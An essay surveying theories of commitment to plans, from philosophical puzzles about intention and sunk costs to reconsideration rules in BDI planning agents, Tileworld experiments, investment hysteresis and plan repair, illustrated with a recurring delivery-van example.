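McClennen could reply that the toxin drinker looks back on the plan without regret, since it brought her a million dollars for one day of illness. Bratman's condition excludes drinking only because he applies it to the afternoon's decision alone. Someone who already thinks that plans should be judged as wholes will want to apply it to the plan instead, so the condition is unlikely to persuade her.

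Mathematics hasn't settled the dispute either. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) builds a model that gives an optimal course of action, but concludes that a rational player can't use it because the recommended action is irrational.

### Judging each moment alone

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden rejects the idea that your past attitudes have any special authority over you. On Hedden's view, the attitudes you ought to have at a time don't depend directly on your attitudes at other times, and your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's.

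One of Hedden's examples is Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, while a conference of physicists who hold the same range of views doesn't. Hedden explains this by saying that the physicists at the conference have different evidence, and that they too would have to agree if they shared all of it. On this account, the example doesn't show that a person must agree with herself over time in a way that she needn't agree with other people.

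Hedden also considers a machine that destroys a traveller's body in New York and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveller. Hedden argues that we don't have to settle this to know what each copy should believe, because we only need to know what evidence each has. If a rule tied a person's present beliefs to her own past beliefs, what each copy should believe would depend on whether she is the traveller.

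This paper concerns belief, but Hedden applies the same approach to action elsewhere. On this approach, the courier should treat "A, 2 p.m." in her diary as she would treat a note from a colleague who knew as much as she did and had more time to think. The entry is evidence that A is a good choice. Her decision may also have had effects; for example, a clerk may be waiting for her. Once she has counted the evidence and the effects, having made the decision gives her no further reason to stick to it.

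If a past decision is no reason to go on, we need to know why it so often looks foolish to switch. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) compares two game shows. In the first, you put a $50 voucher in either a box with a beach holiday or a box with a skiing holiday, and then choose a box to keep. You prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in that box, but then you change your mind and take the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second, a die has determined which of two holidays is in which box. You put the voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of holding the holiday you prefer, but that holiday turns out to be in the other box, so you take that box instead. You lose the voucher both times, but only the first loss looks irrational.

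According to Doody, you could have hidden your change of mind on the first show by taking the beach holiday and the voucher, but you could not have hidden your bad luck on the second. People want to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves, because others prefer steady, predictable partners. They care about this now, so it can give them a reason to be consistent even if no rule of rationality governs their choices over time, a question Doody leaves open.

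The best replies to Hedden concern the process of thinking rather than single attitudes. Podgorski argues in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that norms over time apply to processes, so Hedden's arguments don't apply to them. Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, proposes one such norm, that a rational agent fills in the details of her partial plans. Suppose the courier intends to deliver to A but hasn't found out which entrance to use. At one o'clock she still has time to find out, and a minute later she still does. Her attitudes may not clash at any moment until it is too late, yet her planning has plainly gone wrong. Hedden can answer that a way of thinking is good or bad only because it tends to produce better or worse attitudes at particular times.

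Even if Snedegar is right, this norm wouldn't make the courier's decision a reason to go to A. She would satisfy the norm by finding the right entrance, and giving up the delivery wouldn't violate it, since she would then have no plan to fill in.

### Acting for the sake of the past

The usual rule about sunk costs is also forward-looking. Steele (1996) derives it from economists' definition of an action's cost as the benefits you give up by not taking the next best option.

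Steele was answering the philosopher Robert Nozick, who had pointed out that a tendency to honour sunk costs can be useful. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of a concert. On Friday you think you should go on Saturday, but you expect to feel lazy. If you know that you hate to waste a ticket, you can buy one in advance to make it more likely that you will go. Showing the ticket to a doubtful friend who knows this about you will also help to convince him that you will go. This is a good argument for having the tendency, or at least for exploiting it, but it doesn't settle whether you have a reason on Saturday to count the ticket's price, just as the million dollars didn't settle whether you had a reason to drink.

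Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that what we do now can't change past events, but it can change whether they led to anything. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of people who have made significant sacrifices for a valuable goal. Someone else might reasonably prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain, and so have a reason to complete what those people began. Bratman notes that Kelly extends this to redeeming one's own earlier efforts. Bratman thinks such an aim can be sensible but can't explain willpower in general, since someone who merely resolved in the morning to drink less has made no sacrifice to redeem.

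In another paper from 2019, Doody adds a social reason for continuing. Abandoning a project can reveal that you made a bad bet, while carrying on may let you tell a believable story in which you didn't. If you reasonably care about being someone others want to work with, that can count in favour of going on.

The main objection to Kelly is that none of this is really honouring sunk costs. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) observes that Kelly defends actions people usually describe as honouring sunk costs, more than the honouring itself. If a person wants a sacrifice to have been worthwhile, her present choice can still bring that about. In the inequality, this belongs in V(A), the value of continuing from now on, and an economist could accept it without giving up the rule. The objection is fair, but it also makes it harder to accuse anyone of the fallacy, because an observer who counts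 only money may have left out something the person cares about. The courier probably doesn't care whether her fuel was in vain. If she claims to, we would want to see whether she still cares when she has no other reason to drive on.

Kelly's reason also weakens as a project becomes more likely to fail. Suppose villagers have lost lives building a bridge that is now half finished. Counting only what happens from now on, completing it would be worth 8, and building a new bridge at a better site would be worth 10. If the villagers value the deaths not having been in vain at 3, completing the old bridge is worth 11 and they should finish it. But they redeem the sacrifice only if the bridge stands. If it has a 90% chance of standing and is worth nothing otherwise, continuing is worth 9.9, and they should start again at the new site. At a 50% chance, continuing is worth only 5.5, and any further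 deaths could also be in vain.

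## Rules of commitment in planning programs

Whoever writes a planning program must choose when it will reconsider a decision, whether or not a past decision is ever a reason to continue. Since the late 1980s, researchers have written several rules for this and tested some of them in simulated worlds. Programs are easier to study than people in one respect, because a programmer can change the rule for reconsidering and run the same task again with everything else unchanged.

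Most of these programs are BDI agents, which store beliefs, desires and intentions as separate kinds of data. Suppose such a program now drives the courier's van. It has adopted a plan to deliver to depot A, worth 10, and halfway there it receives the message about depot B, worth 12. Deliberating about B takes time, which reduces the program's payoff by 0.5.

### A filter with an override

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned Bratman's theory of intention into a design for a program, later known as IRMA. It started from the fact that the world can change while an agent is thinking. Planning programs of the time mostly assumed the world would not change until the plan was ready, and decision theory described an ideal agent that could compare all its options at every instant. Neither approach suits an agent with limited time to think in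 changing conditions, such as one driving a van in traffic.

In their design, two processes propose options. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in plans the program has already adopted, so with "deliver to A" in place it might propose gate 1 and gate 2. An opportunity analyser responds to changes in the world, and proposes B when the message arrives. A compatibility filter then checks whether the program could carry out each option along with its existing plans. Both gates pass, and the program deliberates about which to use. B fails because the program has only one parcel and plans to leave it at A.

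Bratman and colleagues suggest that the filter could check something simple, such as whether two activities overlap in time and place, so that it needs less computation than deliberation. They accept that a rough check will let through some options that clash with the plan (a "leaky" filter) or block some that would have fitted (a "clogged" one).

With only this filter, the program would never reconsider A while A remained possible. The design therefore includes an override, a set of conditions under which the program suspends part of its plan and weighs that part against a conflicting option. If the message about B meets one of these conditions, the program compares A and B, and may still choose A. Otherwise it continues with A without comparing them. Bratman and colleagues call the program cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it doesn't.

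When an option clashes with the plan, the program may deliberate and change its plan, deliberate and keep it, ignore an option it would have rejected, or ignore one it would have chosen. Deliberating and keeping the plan wastes time, and ignoring an option it would have rejected is right. In the other two cases, the program is right to deliberate if the change gains more than the deliberation loses, and right to ignore the option if it gains less. The table shows what the van's program ends up with if turning to B loses it 1, 1.8 or 3.

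| Loss from turning | Override: the program deliberates | No override: the program drives on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns to B and gets 10.5 | Gets 10 (mistake) |
| 1.8 | Turns to B and gets 9.7 (mistake) | Gets 10 |
| 3 | Keeps A and gets 9.5 (mistake) | Gets 10 |

When turning loses 1.8, the cautious program finds and takes a better option but still does worse than a program that never looked for one. The bold program passes up an option it would have preferred if it had considered it, but Bratman and colleagues say this doesn't count against its design.

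"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" gives the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and arrives at a dead display with a replacement tube. If she finds that someone has turned the contrast down, reconsidering her plan is immediately worthwhile because she can just turn it back up. If she finds instead that the old tube can be repaired, she may spend so long weighing repair against replacement that a slightly better choice isn't worth the delay.

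No setting of the override avoids every mistake. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider when another way of fixing the display turns up, but she will sometimes waste time on a tube too old to save. If she reconsidered less readily, she would save that time but miss some cheap repairs. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its own override, raising the threshold after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering it after too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment looks harder, because the agent never evaluated the options it ignored.

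The 1988 paper leaves the conditions for an override unspecified. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, describe a test world with a simulated robot, which scores points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid. Cariani reports the rule they used there. The override lets a new hole through when

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v,

where v is a number that the experimenter sets. Applied to the depots, the rule lets B through if v is 1, because 12 − 10 = 2, but not if v is 3.

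This check takes little computing because the robot can see every hole's score, but it ignores distance. In the more elaborate of their two deliberation methods, the robot divides a hole's score by the distance to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs. Suppose the robot is heading for a hole worth 30 that is five steps away and needs two tiles, which are two and three steps from the hole. It rates 30 / (5 + 4 + 6) = 2. A hole worth 24 then opens two steps away and needs one tile, three steps from it, so it rates 24 / (2 + 6) = 3. The robot would choose the new hole if it deliberated, but with v at 0 it never deliberates, because the new hole has fewer points. Cariani considers comparing the options' overall desirability instead, but objects that this would take nearly as much computing as deliberation.

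A high v can look like a commitment bonus. Suppose the switching cost is only 1 and v is 3, so the program drives past B without comparing the depots. An observer who assumed it had compared them would conclude that its bonus and switching cost added up to at least 2. In fact they add up to 1, because the program has no bonus for A. If the programmer lowers v to 1 and runs the journey again, the program deliberates and turns.

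### Goals that persist until a belief changes

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. In their logic, BEL(x, p) means that agent x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) means that p is among x's goals. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. Agent x has a persistent goal p, relative to a condition q, when

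GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)).

An agent x has a persistent goal p, relative to a condition q, if x has the goal of bringing p about, believes that p is not yet true, and must come to believe that p is true, that p never will be, or that q is false before giving up the goal. An intention is a persistent goal of having performed some action.

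In the van example, p is "the parcel is at A" and q is "the sender wants it there". The program keeps its goal until it believes that the parcel has arrived, that it can never arrive, or that the sender no longer wants it at A. The message about B supports none of these beliefs, so the program keeps the goal. If q is instead "no known depot is worth more than A", the message makes q false and the program may drop the goal.

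The choice of q therefore largely determines how firmly the program holds to its plan. With a narrow q, the program will take a 300-mile detour around a flood, because delivery is still possible and the definition doesn't account for time or expense. With a q as broad as "going to A is still the best thing to do", it may have to reassess everything with each new piece of information, which is the work commitment was meant to save.

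Two of the three beliefs end the goal, because in this logic an agent can't have the goal of later bringing about something that it believes is already true or will never be true. Believing that q is false only permits the agent to drop the goal, so a program that learned of the sender's change of mind and still drove on to A would not violate the definition.

The definition also separates what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. Suppose the program expects its delivery to block the loading bay for ten minutes, then learns that the bay is wide enough for two vans. It drops that expectation and doesn't look for another way to block the bay, because blocking it was never a persistent goal.

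### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1995) worked on the same kind of agent, and distinguished three strategies of commitment by the kinds of change that can end an intention. If we leave out the notation for branching futures, an agent that intends φ keeps the intention until:

| Strategy | The intention lasts until |
|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ), or no longer BEL(φ is possible) |
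| Open-minded | BEL(φ), or no longer GOAL(φ is possible) |

A blindly committed agent gives up its intention only when it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it stops believing that success is possible, and an open-minded agent also gives up when success is no longer one of its goals. A single-minded agent gives up slightly more readily than one with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal. If conflicting reports of a fire leave the van's program with no belief about whether it can still deliver to A, a single-minded program gives up, but a program with a persistent goal keeps that goal until it believes that delivery is impossible.

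In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff (2013) represent an agent's beliefs as trees of possible futures. They prune branches from these trees to get the agent's goals, then prune again to get its intentions. In their example, Phil, a member of the House of Representatives, believes he could stand for the House again, stand for the Senate or retire. He doesn't take retirement seriously, so it appears in his belief trees but not in his goal trees. His intention trees contain only the branches he judges best.

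The model includes a condition, strong realism, under which an agent intends only what it also has as a goal and believes to be possible. To keep its intention, a blindly committed program that satisfies this condition has to reject the news that depot A has burned down, because otherwise it would intend something it believed to be impossible.

The next table shows how the van's program responds to three events under each of these rules. The persistent goal is relative to the sender's wanting the parcel at A, and the filter has an override with v set to 1.

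| The program is told that | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded | Persistent goal | Filter and override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has burned down | Drives on | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The sender no longer wants the parcel at A | Drives on | Drives on | Stops if this removes the goal | May stop | Drives on unless another override covers this |
| B is worth 12 | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on unless its goals change | Drives on | Compares A with B |

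Only the program with the override is sure to compare the depots. An open-minded program would change course if some other process replaced "deliver to A" with "deliver to B" among its goals, but the definition of open-mindedness doesn't include that process. The name "open-minded" is therefore generous, because the strategy allows new goals to end an intention but doesn't require the program to look for them.

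### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider. They used a simpler version of Tileworld without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. They also replaced the override with a schedule. Cautious agents deliberated again at every tick, bold agents only after finishing their current plan, and intermediate agents after a fixed number of ticks. "Bold" here describes a fixed policy, though Bratman and colleagues had used it for a single failure to reconsider. Cariani would prefer to call the bold agents stubborn.

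Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed very fast. In a slow world, an agent that reconsiders its plan usually reaches the same answer, so the time is wasted. In a fast world, the hole it is heading for may disappear before the agent gets there, or a nearer one may open.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran a similar comparison on a 20-by-20 grid. Each hole was worth 10 points and lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 ticks. They varied what they call dynamism, the speed of the world's clock relative to the agent's, from 1 to 80. The shortest-lived hole lasted 240 of the agent's moves at a dynamism of 1 but only 3 moves at 80, when the longest-lived hole lasted 12.

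An agent's effectiveness was its score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved, so an agent that collected 300 of a possible 500 points had an effectiveness of 0.6. Making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time-steps. There were 25 trials of 15,000 time-steps each.

The cautious agent did worst when planning took longest, because it planned before every move, while the bold agent planned only once. Suppose a hole is ten moves away and each plan takes 4 time-steps. The bold agent reaches the hole in 14 time-steps, and the cautious agent needs 50. At a rate of 20 clock ticks per time-step, the bold agent's trip takes 280 ticks and the cautious agent's takes 1,000, by which time even the longest-lived hole has gone.

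When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the world's rate of change reached about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. Schut and Wooldridge say this fits the intuition that an agent should stick to a plan when little is likely to change. But the usual reason for sticking to a plan is that replanning takes time. It took none here, so the bold agent's lead in slowly changing worlds needs another explanation.

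In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack found no rate of change at which caution worked better. She used a richer Tileworld, where the agent had to keep itself fuelled, could build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and earned extra points for matching tiles to the shapes of holes. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

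The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate. Its lead grew and then shrank as the world sped up. The t-statistic, which compares the size of a difference with the variation expected by chance, was 1.12 at a rate of 1, 7.00 at 20 and 0.71 at 60. Of these three values, only the one at 20 is statistically significant. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because the agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything, so their scores could not differ much.

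Pollack explains the rise and fall of the filter's advantage by two effects that both grow with the rate of change. As more options appear and the agent has less time to respond to them, avoiding needless thought helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each opportunity it misses matters more. The advantage grows until the second effect starts increasing faster than the first, and then it shrinks.

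These experiments don't give a single rate of change at which an agent should become cautious. Pollack added goals and trade-offs to Tileworld because the original gave an agent little to deliberate about. If deliberation took longer in her version, interrupting a plan would have lost more, which may be why caution never gave better results. The two sets of experiments also used different rules for reconsidering, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

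### Putting a price on deliberation

If the best policy depends on the rate of change, a programmer who doesn't know that rate can't choose it in advance. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an adaptive agent that decides at each step whether to reconsider. They adapted Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 rule, which treats deliberation as an action with its own value.

At any moment, the agent has a default action, usually the next step of its current plan. It can carry out that action, or deliberate and perhaps find a better one. Schut and Wooldridge write the value of a deliberation d as

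U(d) = S(d) − TC(|d|).

S(d) is the estimated benefit of deliberating, which is the value of the action the agent would take after deliberating minus the value of the default action. TC(|d|) is the value the agent loses by spending time |d| on deliberation. The agent deliberates if U(d) is positive and otherwise acts. In the courier's original calculation, S was 0.3 and TC was 0.5, so U was −0.2 and she was right to drive on.

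Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, compare Russell and Wefald's rule with another approach, in which the agent divides its time among procedures that give better answers the longer they run. Under Russell and Wefald's rule, the agent only has to choose between thinking and acting, but this can still require a lot of computing because the agent would have to consider every series of thoughts that might follow. Russell and Wefald simplify the problem by valuing one computation at a time, as if the agent would act immediately afterwards.

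This simplification can make an agent act too soon. Suppose the van's program assigns equal odds to B being worth 9 or 12, and equal odds to turning losing 1 or 5. On average, B is worth 10.5 and turning loses 3. The program can ask about the depot or the road, and each question loses it 0.1. If it asks only about the depot, the best result is 12 − 3 = 9. If it asks only about the road, the best result is 10.5 − 1 = 9.5. Both are worse than going to A, so neither question alone could change the van's course. The rule therefore gives each question a value of −0.1, and the program asks neither. Asking both would lose only 0.2 and give a one-in-four chance of finding that B is worth 12 and turning loses 1. That result beats going to A by 1, so the chance of it is worth 0.25.

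In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge reduced the rule to a quick test. The agent keeps moving if

distance to its hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes.

The estimate covers holes that have appeared since the agent last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 squares and two new holes are likely to have appeared, the right-hand side is 5. An agent 4 squares from its hole keeps going, while one 7 squares away deliberates. Dividing by the number of new holes is a rough adjustment, because the nearest hole is likely to be closer when there are more of them.

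When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, the adaptive agent's effectiveness came very close to the bold agent's, with far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge consider this a success for the adaptive agent, which is fair if moving uses fuel or causes wear, but their effectiveness score doesn't account for either.

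They also measured how much of each plan the adaptive agent carried out before replanning, from 0 (a single step) to 1 (the whole plan). This measure of commitment fell as the world sped up, as one would expect. It also fell when planning took longer, although Russell and Wefald's rule should make an agent deliberate less in that case.

The likely reason is that the Tileworld test has no term for the time planning takes. The longer the agent plans, the more new holes appear, so the right-hand side of the test shrinks and the agent deliberates again sooner. Schut and Wooldridge defend this behaviour by arguing that a plan that took longer to make is more likely to be out of date. They may be right, but the test would produce the same behaviour even if replanning took more time than it was worth.

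The experiment also made the agent's task easier than it would usually be. The agent saw the whole grid, and its moves never failed. The programmers told it how often holes appeared, and that distribution stayed fixed. They proposed that later agents learn such distributions themselves.

Cariani objects that the test ignores what the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. A later version by Schut and colleagues also included a model based on partially observable Markov decision processes, a method for choosing a series of actions when the agent can't see the full state of the world. Cariani thinks applying it to Tileworld raises similar problems.

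He also doubts that the simple test counts as reasoning about reasoning, because the agent only checks a few features of its surroundings. That is not necessarily a fault, since an override has to take little computation. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a clashing option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. A message that gives B's value as 12 could meet this standard, but one that only names the depot and leaves the program to find out the rest might not.

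### Revision triggered by a lost premise

A program can also store the reasons for each step and abandon the step when one of those reasons no longer holds. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2011) examines this method in agents that divide large tasks into subtasks, including some built with Soar, a general architecture for such programs.

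When one of these agents starts a subtask, it opens a separate store for the subtask's conclusions. The architecture can also record a "support set", the statements at higher levels that led to the subtask. If one of those statements disappears, the architecture deletes the subtask and everything in its store. Suppose the van's program has the subtask "drive to gate 2", supported by "deliver to A" and "gate 2 is open". When the program records that gate 2 has closed, it deletes the subtask and chooses another gate. It doesn't have to calculate whether reconsidering is worthwhile, and the programmer doesn't have to write a special rule for closed gates.

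The method works well for what Wray and Laird call entailments, which are conclusions the program can derive directly from current facts, because the program can withdraw them when the facts change. But a program must also store some information that it can't derive afresh at each moment, such as a count or a memory. Wray and Laird call these stored items assumptions. Unless the architecture tracks what an assumption depended on, the assumption can remain after its basis no longer holds.

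The main example is TacAir-Soar, whose agents fly simulated military aircraft and have more than 450 subtasks, sometimes stacked more than ten deep. An agent with permission to use deadly force chooses a defensive attack if enemy planes outnumber friendly ones, and an offensive attack otherwise. To decide, it has to count the relevant planes, excluding non-combatants, and store the result as an assumption.

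Suppose an agent counts three enemy planes and two friendly ones, and begins a defensive attack. One enemy plane then flees. The sides are now equal, so the agent should switch to an offensive attack, but it continues the defensive one because its stored count of enemy planes is still three. An observer might wrongly think that the agent was too committed to its tactic.

A programmer could write rules to delete each assumption when its grounds change, but would have to foresee how every subtask might depend on the levels above it. Wray and Laird prefer to have the architecture handle this through Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, which records the higher-level facts on which a subtask's assumptions depend and deletes the whole subtask when one of those facts changes. They report that the method was effective in tests. However, it can cause unnecessary work. If five enemy planes face two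 friendly ones and one enemy flees, the agent may delete its count, start again and choose the same defensive attack.

Even a complete record of these dependencies wouldn't make the van's program consider B. The message doesn't remove any reason for going to A, because the depot is still open and the sender still wants the parcel there. The programmer could add "no better depot is known" to the support set, or similarly to Cohen and Levesque's condition q. But then the program would have to check each message for a better depot, which is what the override is for.

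Schut and Wooldridge describe a related method by Veloso, Pollack and Cox, in which the program monitors features of the world that matter to its plan and treats a change in any of them as a reason to replan. They point out that the choice of features depends heavily on the task. The program also has to detect the change. If depot A burns down and no report of the fire reaches the van, the support set stays the same and the van keeps driving towards A.

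## The cost of changing plans

Even a planning program that processes every message, reconsiders its plan immediately and values each depot correctly should sometimes keep a plan it wouldn't choose if it were starting now. The cost of turning round was enough to keep the courier on the road to A, though she knew what both depots were worth and neither value was going to change. When values can change later, a fixed cost of changing course justifies more persistence than the size of that cost alone would suggest.

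### Opening and closing a route

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit (1989) studied a firm that pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it, while the price of its product follows a random walk. The best policy has two trigger prices. The firm should enter only when the price exceeds running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leave only when the price is below running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between the two triggers, the firm stays as it is, whether active or idle.

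A simpler case, in which income changes only once, shows where the gap comes from. Suppose opening a new route costs a delivery company 100, which it can't get back. Running the route costs another 100 a year, and closing it is free. The interest rate is 10%, and all income arrives at the end of the year.

If income will never change, the company should open the route when income is at least 110, because a profit of 10 a year is worth 100 at that interest rate. Once the route is open, the company should close it only if income is below 100. The gap of 10 is the interest on the opening cost.

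Now suppose that after the first year income will rise or fall by 24, with equal odds, and then stay there. At an income of 120, opening the route would make money on average, but the company would do better to wait a year. At the end of that year, a company that opened at once has earned a profit of 20, but it has spent 100 and lost 10 in interest. If income has risen to 144, a company that waited now spends the 100 that the first has already spent. If income has fallen to 96, the first closes its route and the second never opens one. On average, opening at once leaves a company worse off by 110 − 20 − ½ × 100 = 40. The two choices are equally good only at an income of 130, where a fall to 106 would leave a route worth keeping but not worth opening.

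The company should also be patient with a route that is losing money. At an income of 80, the route will lose 20 this year, but there is an even chance that income will then rise to 104. A profit of 4 a year is worth 40, so an even chance of it is worth 20, which makes up for the loss. If the company had closed the route, it wouldn't reopen it at an income of 104, because a profit of 4 doesn't cover the interest on the 100 that reopening would cost.

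| | Open at | Close below |
|---|---|---|
| Income never changes | 110 | 100 |
| Income rises or falls by 24 after a year | 130 | 80 |

The opening cost alone produces a gap of 10, and the value of waiting adds 40. That 40 depends on the opening cost, because a company that could open and close for free would have no reason to wait. It also depends on the company being able to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) stresses that firms can't undo most investments but can delay them. If a rival would take the route tomorrow, the company should open it at any income above about 98, accepting a small loss this year for the chance that income will rise.

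The company stays open because it would have to spend another 100 to come back. The 100 it has already spent does not affect the decision. But an observer who saw the company lose money at an income of 90, and knew that closing was free, might attribute its persistence to a commitment bonus of at least 10. The value of keeping a choice open should be counted in V(A), the value of continuing.

In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) found substantial hysteresis, a gap between the conditions that lead firms to invest and those that lead them to leave, even when sunk costs were small. He offers this as an explanation of why firms stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. The behaviour fits the theory, but managers' reluctance to admit failure could also explain it. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but that greater volatility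 does not always justify more patience, because its effect depends on the process behind it. When shocks last longer, well-established firms become more likely to leave.

### Mending a plan or making a new one

The company could only open or close its route. An agent with a plan of many steps can also repair the plan, changing the steps that no longer work and keeping the rest. The alternative is replanning, which means making a new plan from scratch. If one of the courier's thirty customers is out, she can repair her round by putting another delivery in that slot, or replan by drawing up the whole round again.

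Repairing a plan is not guaranteed to take less effort than making a new one, though it seems likely to. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) studied simple formal problems in which the planner must get from a starting state to a goal using actions that change which facts are true. They proved that in the worst case, adapting an old plan is no easier than planning from scratch. The old plan may contain nothing useful for the new problem, so the planner still has all the work to do.

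They also studied conservative modification, in which the planner must keep as many of the old steps as possible. In general this is about as hard as planning from scratch, since both problems are PSPACE-complete and no fast general method is known for such problems. But for some restricted kinds of problem, a planner can quickly tell whether any plan exists, while telling whether one exists that keeps a given number of old steps is NP-complete, again with no known fast method. This holds even when the old and new goals differ by a single fact. The courier might easily find a new round that works, but to keep as much of the old one as possible, she must also work out which stops she can keep.

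Nebel and Koehler conclude that a planner should try to keep as much of its old plan as possible only when preserving those steps is itself a goal. But their proofs concern the hardest cases, and repairing a plan may still be quicker than making a new one in the cases an agent usually meets.

In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued that keeping the old steps often matters. They used "plan stability" to mean the similarity between an old plan and its replacement, and built a method for repairing plans on an existing planner, LPG. In their tests, repair kept more of the old plan than replanning did, and it could also find a new plan more efficiently. In one test domain, DriverLog-Time, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%, according to their figures as quoted by Tewari. Repair's advantage grew with the size of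 the problem.

A planner that starts from scratch has no reason to prefer the old steps, so it will replace many that still work whenever another plan looks as good. The 66.0% therefore doesn't measure how much the disruption had spoiled. The extra changes may do no harm if nobody else knows the plan, but they can if others have already acted on it. The clerk at A may have kept a loading bay free, for example, and a dispatcher may have approved the round.

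### When to repair, replan or give up

Tewari builds these considerations into a model that gives a best response to damage. The first step is to measure the damage, which can spread from one action to others. If the courier can't collect a key, she can't open the lock-up, load the parcels inside it or deliver them. Tewari counts an action as damaged if it has become impossible or if it depends, directly or through other actions, on one that has become impossible.

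If a single action fails at random in a plan of n actions, the expected number of damaged actions is

1 + R/n,

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other. In a plan of thirty actions where each depends on the one before, R is 435 and the average damage is 15.5 actions. If the same thirty actions form five separate chains of six, R is 75 and the average is 3.5. These figures can overstate the damage, because if a neighbour has a spare key, the courier changes one action and the rest of her plan still works.

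The agent can then repair the plan, replan, or abandon the goal. Write d for the share of the plan that is damaged and V for the value of the best plan now available. The three options are worth:

- Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ δ_R(d) n
- Replan: V − c_P − σ δ_P n
- Abandon: W

Here c_R(d) and c_P are the costs of working out the repair and the new plan. Δ(d) is how far the repaired plan falls short of the best one. δ_R(d) and δ_P measure how much each response changes the plan, per action, counting both removals and additions. The stability price σ is the cost of each unit of change to people or programs that rely on the old plan. W is the value of giving up, perhaps by handing the problem to someone else.

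In Tewari's baseline, n is 30, V is 40 and c_P is 3. Replanning moves the plan by 0.8 per action, or 24 units in all. Repair costs 6d^1.2, falls short of the best plan by 8d^1.5, and moves the plan by 0.25d per action. Repair is therefore better than replanning when

6d^1.2 + 8d^1.5 + 7.5σd < 3 + 24σ.

If σ is 0, the two sides are equal when d is about 0.32, so the agent should repair up to nine damaged actions and replan if there are more. If σ is 0.25, the right-hand side rises to 9 and the threshold rises to about 0.65, so the agent should repair up to nineteen. The table gives the total loss from each response.

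| Share damaged | Repair, σ = 0 | Replan, σ = 0 | Repair, σ = 0.25 | Replan, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 3 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10.3 | 3 | 11.8 | 9 |

When half the plan is damaged, an agent that nobody relies on should start again, but an agent with a stability price of 0.25 should repair its plan. This holds even though repair saves only about 0.4 in planning costs and leaves the agent with a plan worth about 2.8 less than a new one.

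Whether the agent should repair or replan also depends on how the plan's actions are arranged. With σ at 0, the failure of any of the first 21 actions in a single chain of thirty damages at least ten actions, so the agent should replan. If the thirty actions are split into five chains of six, one failure damages at most six, so the agent should always repair.

Giving up becomes the best response to deep damage when the stability price is high. Suppose giving up is worth W = 30. With a stability price of 0.25, replanning is worth 31, slightly more than giving up. At 0.3, replanning is worth only 29.8, so the agent should never do it. It should repair the plan if less than about 0.69 of it is damaged, and otherwise abandon the goal. If giving up were worth only 20 and the stability price were 0.7, the agent should repair the plan even when every action was damaged, because repair would be worth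 20.75 and replanning 20.2. Tewari calls this lock-in. The result is strange because a repair on that scale leaves little of the old plan to protect. It follows from the baseline assumption that repairing a wholly damaged plan still moves it by only 0.25 per action.

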